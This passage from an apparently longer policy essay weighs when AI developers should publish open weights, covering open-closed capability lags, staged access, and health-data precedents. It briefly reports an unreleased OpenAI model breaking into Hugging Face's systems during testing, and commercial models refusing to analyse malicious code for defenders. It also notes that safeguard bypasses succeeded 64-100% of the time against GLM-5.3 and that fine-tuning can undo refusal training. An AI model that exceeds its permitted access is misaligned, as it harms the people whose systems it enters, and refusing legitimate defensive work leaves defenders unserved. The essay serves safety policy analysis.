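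An absolute limit depends much more on forecasting later attacks than a comparison does, because errors in the forecast no longer cancel out. The developer has to leave a margin for those attacks, which DeepSeek sets by expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin for top-tier models. An absolute limit can also stop a release that would change very little, if several equally dangerous models are already public.

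### Who has to justify the decision

When the evidence does not settle whether a release is safe, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. Under this approach, developers can publish until someone shows that a release would be dangerous. NTIA acknowledged that such evidence might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability.

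In 2015, Narayanan and colleagues objected to a similar presumption about data, that a file stripped of names and other obvious identifiers was safe to publish unless critics showed otherwise. They wanted publishers to bear more of the burden of proof, under a weak version of the precautionary principle.

In its strongest form, the precautionary principle bars any action with an uncertain risk until whoever proposes it proves that the risk is acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this forbids every option, including doing nothing, since withholding medical data could also lead to deaths. Narayanan and colleagues want public release to require a justification instead of being the default, but they do not ask publishers to prove that the risk is zero. They want publishers who rely on ad hoc de-identification to choose the narrowest release likely to achieve the intended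 benefit. They oppose turning this into a single legal requirement because datasets differ too much.

An AI developer following the same approach would first name the benefit it expects, such as letting hospitals use the model without sending patient records to another company. It would then explain why a hosted service, a weaker model or access for selected users could not provide that benefit. It would also have to say how long it expects the model to stay below the danger threshold as attackers improve it, and why. DeepSeek has agreed to do a small part of this by describing, in its future model cards, the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing.

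Narayanan and colleagues also mention a stricter test, under which a data publisher would have to show that the release would do more good than harm even if every record had a name attached. A model developer applying this test would assume that attackers eventually get the most dangerous performance the weights allow. The developer would not have to forecast how fast attackers improve, but would have to estimate the worst case. Developers have no such estimate for a large general model, though a small translation model might pass easily.

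The researchers thought that unlimited public release would almost never be the best choice for a dataset. That conclusion may not apply to weights. A data publisher can often keep the dataset on its own computer and let other people query it, but a hospital that must keep its records in the building needs its own copy of the model.

### The case for publishing

Published weights let people outside the large companies study how models work and how they fail. Much of the research on how attackers remove safeguards, including TamperBench and the retests of TAR, required models that anyone could download and alter. Companies give some outsiders special access to closed models. But Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) that such access is much harder to get for academics who study offensive hacking.

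Published weights also reach people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is the need to prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. If a few companies own all the strongest models, they can decide who uses them, at what price and for what purposes. Governments can regulate those companies, but customers who depend on a hosted model have no copy to use if the company changes the terms.

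Defenders sometimes need an open model because closed ones refuse to help them. After an OpenAI model broke into its systems in 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial American models to analyse the attack. They refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. The article *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that had a similar problem when it asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own product for security flaws. Giving verified defenders better access to closed models could solve part of this problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it.

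These benefits do not all require equally capable models. A speech model or a plant-disease model can be very useful while staying far below any danger threshold. But defenders need models about as good as the attackers', and a weak open model does little to limit the power of companies that own much stronger ones. The case for publishing therefore remains strong for some models that come close to a hacking threshold. It is weaker for models that come close to a biological-weapons threshold, because a company can often fix a software flaw in days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

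### When an older release stops mattering

Stronger open models soon overtake most releases. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index of general ability. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model from November 2025, scored 153.5.

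Later figures suggest a similar delay. Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index at 5 points on 1 September 2026. It also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. On another index that day, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. *Media Monitor* reported that the top eight were all closed by mid-October, so the gap may have widened again.

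The lag in hacking is about as short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December in general ability but one from February in hacking. A developer that relied only on the general lag would have expected this hacking ability to become public two months later than it did.

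An older release stops adding much risk once attackers can download a newer model that does the dangerous task better, at a similar cost and on similar machines. A newer closed model does not have this effect, because its provider can refuse requests and close accounts. A newer open model may not have it either:

- The newer model may need much more expensive hardware.
- Its developer may have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, so that an older model knows more about the subject.
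- It may be better in general but worse at the dangerous task, especially if the older model was a specialised one, such as a model of viral proteins.

When a newer model overtakes an old one, it also limits what the old model adds only from then on. Any harm attackers have already done with the old model remains, and the newer model may still be unsafe.

### When other developers publish anyway

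If similar weights will soon be public anyway, a developer that withholds its own mostly gains time. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that can build working attacks on software by itself. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind.

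In tests by Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So the restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a few months' head start, but only the flaws fixed in that time are harder to exploit now.

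Z.ai also held back its model's weights, but for only two weeks, to test and strengthen the model's protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and attackers can undo it. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). DeepSeek published its policy less than four months later. If other developers follow, holding back weights could achieve more than a short delay.

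A developer's decision to withhold weights makes less difference when more developers might publish an equally capable model. Suppose five other developers each have a 40% chance of publishing one within six months, independently of the others. If a sixth developer holds back, the chance that no such model is public after six months is 0.6^5, or about 8%. With only one other developer, it is 60%. Each developer can therefore reason that its own decision hardly matters, even though their decisions together determine whether such a model becomes public.

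Developers' decisions about publishing weights are not fully independent, because they learn from each other's releases. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese companies first built their language models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A developer that publishes today may help others catch up sooner, so it can't assume its release won't affect their progress.

People in the United States disagree about how to respond to the Chinese models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants American companies to develop more open models, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Lawfare repeats an anonymous source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies regularly lobby the US government to ban open weights. Mozilla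 wrote in September 2026 that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep similar abilities from malicious users elsewhere. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models because it will otherwise leave the field to China. Such models could give companies and defenders a better choice, but attackers would still pick whichever model suits them best. They would not replace GLM-5.3 with a safer American model unless it were also more capable, and its safeguards would then have to withstand fine-tuning.

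The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of them, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and one month is little evidence about the following years.

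### One decision under two assumptions

GLM-5.3 also shows how much a developer can improve a model it has already released. Z.ai announced it two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Tests of GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured those gains. However, Z.ai did this training itself, as it did with GLM-5.1, and outsiders might have achieved much less.

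Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the model from the earlier numerical example, which tests at a tenth of the dangerous level of effective compute. The best existing open model tests at a fifteenth. Known enhancements multiply either model's effective compute by 5, which brings the new one to half the dangerous level and the existing one to a third. The developer does not know whether this multiplier will stay at 5 or grow by a factor of 1.5 each year.

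Suppose the effective compute of the best open model grows tenfold a year if other companies keep publishing. These numbers are invented, though the tenfold rate matches the low end of an earlier estimate for training compute.

| | Gains stop at a factor of 5 | Gains grow 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The new model crosses the threshold | Never | After 1.7 years |
| Another open model crosses it, if other companies keep publishing | After about 6 months | After about 5 months |
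| An existing open model crosses it, if other companies stop today | Never | After 2.7 years |

Comparing the new model with existing ones gives the same answer in both columns, because the new model is 1.5 times as strong either way. Under an absolute limit, the developer can publish if gains stop, but if gains grow, the model fails any limit that has to hold for more than 1.7 years.

Whether that failure matters depends on whether the other companies keep publishing weights. If they do, attackers will have a stronger model more than a year before this one becomes dangerous. If they stop, publishing this model gives attackers the dangerous ability a year earlier than they would otherwise get it. A developer that estimates a 50% chance that the gains grow and an independent 30% chance that the other companies stop would put the probability of giving attackers this earlier access at 15%.

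The developer can reduce that risk by waiting. At tenfold growth a year, another company should publish an equally strong model in about two months, and the developer's release would then add little. If none appears, the developer learns that the other companies may have stopped and that its decision matters more than it thought. Under Narayanan and colleagues' proposed approach, the developer would have to explain why the benefits of publishing could not wait those two months.

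## Staged access before publication

A developer that isn't sure whether to publish a model's weights can widen access in steps, first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders, then to the public through its own servers, and finally as a download. Until the last step, the developer can still respond to new attacks. Institutions that hold health data have restricted and reopened access in similar ways since 2008, with mixed results.

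### Restricting and reopening genetic data

After the 2008 attack on pooled genetic statistics, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, closed public access to such statistics from the studies they paid for. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) reports that scientists disagreed widely about the decision. NIH moved the statistics to controlled access, where researchers must apply for the data and accept conditions on its use.

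NIH relaxed the rule ten years later, on 1 November 2018 (University of Miami, *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy*, 2018). Anyone could again use the pooled results of most NIH-funded studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, says that the results help scientists work out which genetic variants contribute to disease, and that the risk to participants was low. The only people NIH knew to have detected a participant from pooled results were researchers showing that it was possible. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) adds that open summaries could reduce requests for individual records, which are more sensitive.

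The agency kept an exception for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits. Research institutions can ask NIH to keep access to those results controlled. For older studies, they had until 1 May 2019 to make that request or ask for more time.

Attackers had data to work with despite the restriction, because scientists kept publishing pooled results in papers and other groups built large public databases of them. Ten years without a known attack is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if the restriction had kept all the data from attackers, although secret attacks remain possible.

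NIH could lift a restriction that proved overcautious, but it could not have undone a release that proved too open, because closing access in 2008 did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. In December 2025 the agency proposed tighter rules for many kinds of human data, partly for national security reasons. The proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would not require controls on data researchers had already shared, and it lists pooled genetic results among the data that typically should not need controls.

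NIH also applies controlled access to some AI models. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers who train a generative model on controlled genetic data may share its weights only with collaborators NIH has also approved, and must delete the weights when the project ends. These rules apply until NIH issues further guidance.

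### Working on data without taking it away

A secure processing environment is a computer system that lets researchers analyse sensitive data while the operator keeps control of it. As Brännvall and colleagues describe it, the operator gives each user a defined role, logs what they do, limits their computing power and stops them from importing outside data without permission. Before any result leaves, it must pass an "airlock" review of whether it could reveal something about a person. These controls restrict the auxiliary data and computation that make attacks on published files more effective over time.

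UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers, ran a system of this kind without the airlock. From 2012, approved researchers could download de-identified data if they agreed to delete it after their project. UK Biobank introduced an online platform in 2020, and in mid-2024 it began requiring nearly all researchers to work there. The platform had controls against downloading participants' records, but nobody checked the files researchers took out as results.

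In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, and it then found two more offers. It believes nobody bought the data. According to its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), a postgraduate student had used a registered colleague's login to export data, and in another case a temporary employee had done the same. UK Biobank had approved the projects, but its approval process didn't control who used the accounts.

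UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. It cannot shut off the copies that researchers downloaded under the old system, so it has to ask them to delete the data and audit whether they did. UK Biobank's chief executive announced in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that the platform would reopen in phases from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Staff would then check a limited number of outputs by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Researchers were still waiting in mid-September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that UK Biobank would also check researchers and institutions more closely and monitor more actively for violations.

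Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that approving people before they get access is not enough, and that oversight has to continue while they use the data.

### Six steps to published weights

The table applies the same idea to an AI model. The last column suggests what a developer should know before opening the next step.

| Who has access | What the developer can learn about later attacks | What it can still undo | Evidence for opening the next step |
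|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | What known methods achieve, including malicious fine-tuning | Almost everything, since it can retrain or delete the model | Staff with full access to the weights can't bring the model near the threshold |
| Vetted outside testers | Whether other teams have better methods | Access, but not what the testers have learned | Several independent teams improve little on the staff's results |
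| Selected defenders | What experts achieve on real problems over weeks or months | Access, but not knowledge of the flaws they found | Defenders have fixed the worst flaws, and monitoring catches staged misuse |
| The public, through a monitored service | Which prompts and scaffolds work best among many users | Access and the model's behaviour, but not answers already given | New prompts and scaffolds have stopped bringing large gains |
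| Users of hosted fine-tuning | What training on other people's data adds | Access, and the altered models, which stay on its servers | The best altered model leaves a margin for as long as the weights will matter |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only what outsiders report | Nothing that people have already downloaded | |

The first step carries risks too, as OpenAI learned when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Competitors can also use a hosted model's answers to help build similar models, although the provider may forbid it. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in this way during the final phase of Inkling's training.

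The last step, publishing the weights, requires much stronger evidence than the others. In the earlier safety-margin example, where attackers' gains grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, a model needed a margin of 3.7 to stay safe for six months and 23 to stay safe for five years. A model that tests at a tenth of the dangerous level has a margin of 10, so its developer could offer it as a hosted service and retest it every six months, but could not publish the weights under a five-year standard.

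Some technical methods fall between hosting and publishing. A developer could put part of the model on users' machines and keep the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that sending data between the two parts slows the model down. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current systems can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, but large language models have thousands of times as many.

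Access also keeps widening after publication. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on one's own hardware takes at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000. An attacker could rent the chips for about $16 an hour, at the hourly rate of $2 per chip assumed earlier for gpt-oss. Smaller models that imitate a large one can run on a personal computer, and simple interfaces let people without technical skills use them. The number of capable attackers can therefore grow for years even if the developer releases nothing more.

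### GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Fable 5

OpenAI called its 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model, a "staged release." Over nine months it published the weights of four versions, from one with about 120 million parameters in February to the full model with 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and other problems.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with weaker models. No stage could be reversed, but the early ones let outsiders attack the weights while less was at stake, which hosted access can't do. What outsiders found may not hold for the larger version, since a stronger model can gain more from the same enhancement. OpenAI also couldn't control the timing. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own replica of the largest version, about two and a half months before OpenAI released the original.

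Anthropic staged access to hosted models in 2026. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June, according to its launch announcement. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

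This sequence covers the steps from selected defenders to a monitored public service. It says little about publishing weights, because Anthropic published none.

Whether the defenders had enough time depends on how many flaws remain. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos describes two possibilities. AI may have moved just past human ability, which would leave a huge but finite number of flaws to find and fix. Or each new model may reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. In the first case, a developer could open the next stage of access when defenders stop finding serious flaws. In the second, a quiet period would show only that defenders had found what they could with this model, and a better scaffold might uncover more.

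### Thinking Machines' proposal

On 31 July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed releasing models in stages, ending with published weights. Developers would assess both whether the model itself is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against its misuse are ready. The stages could include monitored access through the company's servers, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Thinking Machines says the developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage and use what it learns to decide on the next.

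Under the second question, a model can become safe enough to publish without changing. If defenders have used the hosted version to fix the flaws the model can find, its weights are less useful to an attacker. The company acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, and that widening access always lets in more people who could misuse them. It wants to move through the stages quickly because lessons from an old model soon lose their value.

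Thinking Machines had not taken Inkling through all these stages. Outside testers had early access, but Axios reported that hosted fine-tuning became available at the same time as the weights. The company therefore could not watch how the public fine-tuned the model before releasing the weights. Axios also reported that the company was already training more powerful models, which could be the first real test of its proposal.

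### What the hosted steps can miss

Users of a hosted service can't edit the weights, so the service won't reveal new forms of abliteration or new ways to undo tamper-resistant training. It may not fully reveal what scaffolds can do either. A commenter on *Staged release*, a forum post about the practice, points out that rate limits and monitoring can prevent some uses of scaffolds. These restrictions make the service safer, but they also hide what an attacker could achieve without them.

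The number of people attacking the model also matters. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a method that takes the model over the threshold. Fifty vetted testers would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one, while 5,000 hostile users of a public service would have a more than 99% chance. The developer would learn of a successful attack only if its monitoring detected it.

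Staged access can make up for having too few testers more easily than for having too little time. If attackers' gains grow 1.5 times a year, they grow by a factor of 1.2 in six months and 7.6 in five years, so a developer would see only a small part of the growth during a six-month stage. The developer might not even be able to tell whether gains are growing, because the example of safety margins allowed for a measurement error of a factor of 1.5, which is larger than six months of growth.

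Waiting also reduces the risk by shortening the time between the model's publication and the point when newer open models overtake it. If that point is two years away, publishing now requires a margin of 2.25 for later methods, while publishing after six months requires 1.8.

### Hosted fine-tuning and paid attacks

Hosted fine-tuning lets a developer see what other people's training data can add to a model. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using it as a step toward publication would usually leave the data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse. They argue that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing.

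That is true of users who worry only about the provider blocking them. Someone who fears that the provider will report them to the police can wait for the weights and work in private, especially if the developer has announced a release date. The provider also usually decides which training methods the service offers, so users may be unable to try unusual ones.

Paid contests give skilled people a reason to attack the model early and report what they find. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, but it announced the contest when it published the weights, too late for the results to affect the release. A contest before publication could pay for each confirmed improvement on the developer's best score, which would measure the elicitation gap directly.

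Contestants could attack the weights themselves inside a secure processing environment. An airlock may work better for weights than for health records because a large model is hard to smuggle out. If the operator let out no more than one gigabyte a day, a 600-gigabyte model would take about 20 months to steal, while a table of patient records would take much less time. But the controls would weaken the test. Contestants who need permission to import training data and can use only the computing power the operator provides may achieve less than an attacker without these restrictions.

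Prizes also won't uncover every method. A criminal may expect to earn more by keeping a method secret, and nobody can submit one that depends on next year's models.

### Who gets access, and who publishes first

Vetting favours people the developer already knows or can easily check. A large software company can negotiate early access, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not know whom to ask. This is unfair to the people left out, and it makes the results less informative because testers from similar organisations tend to try similar methods. A developer could reserve some places for applicants it has no connection with and choose among the qualified ones by lottery.

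The developer also can't make its competitors wait. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If each of the first five steps takes two months, the weights come out after ten months, but open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months. By then a competitor may have published an equally capable model, and the earlier steps would have protected the public only until that happened.

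Longer stages reveal more about later attacks, but they make it less likely that defenders can act on the results before a similar model is public. A developer can save some time by overlapping the stages, for example by running a contest in a secure environment while selected defenders use the hosted model.
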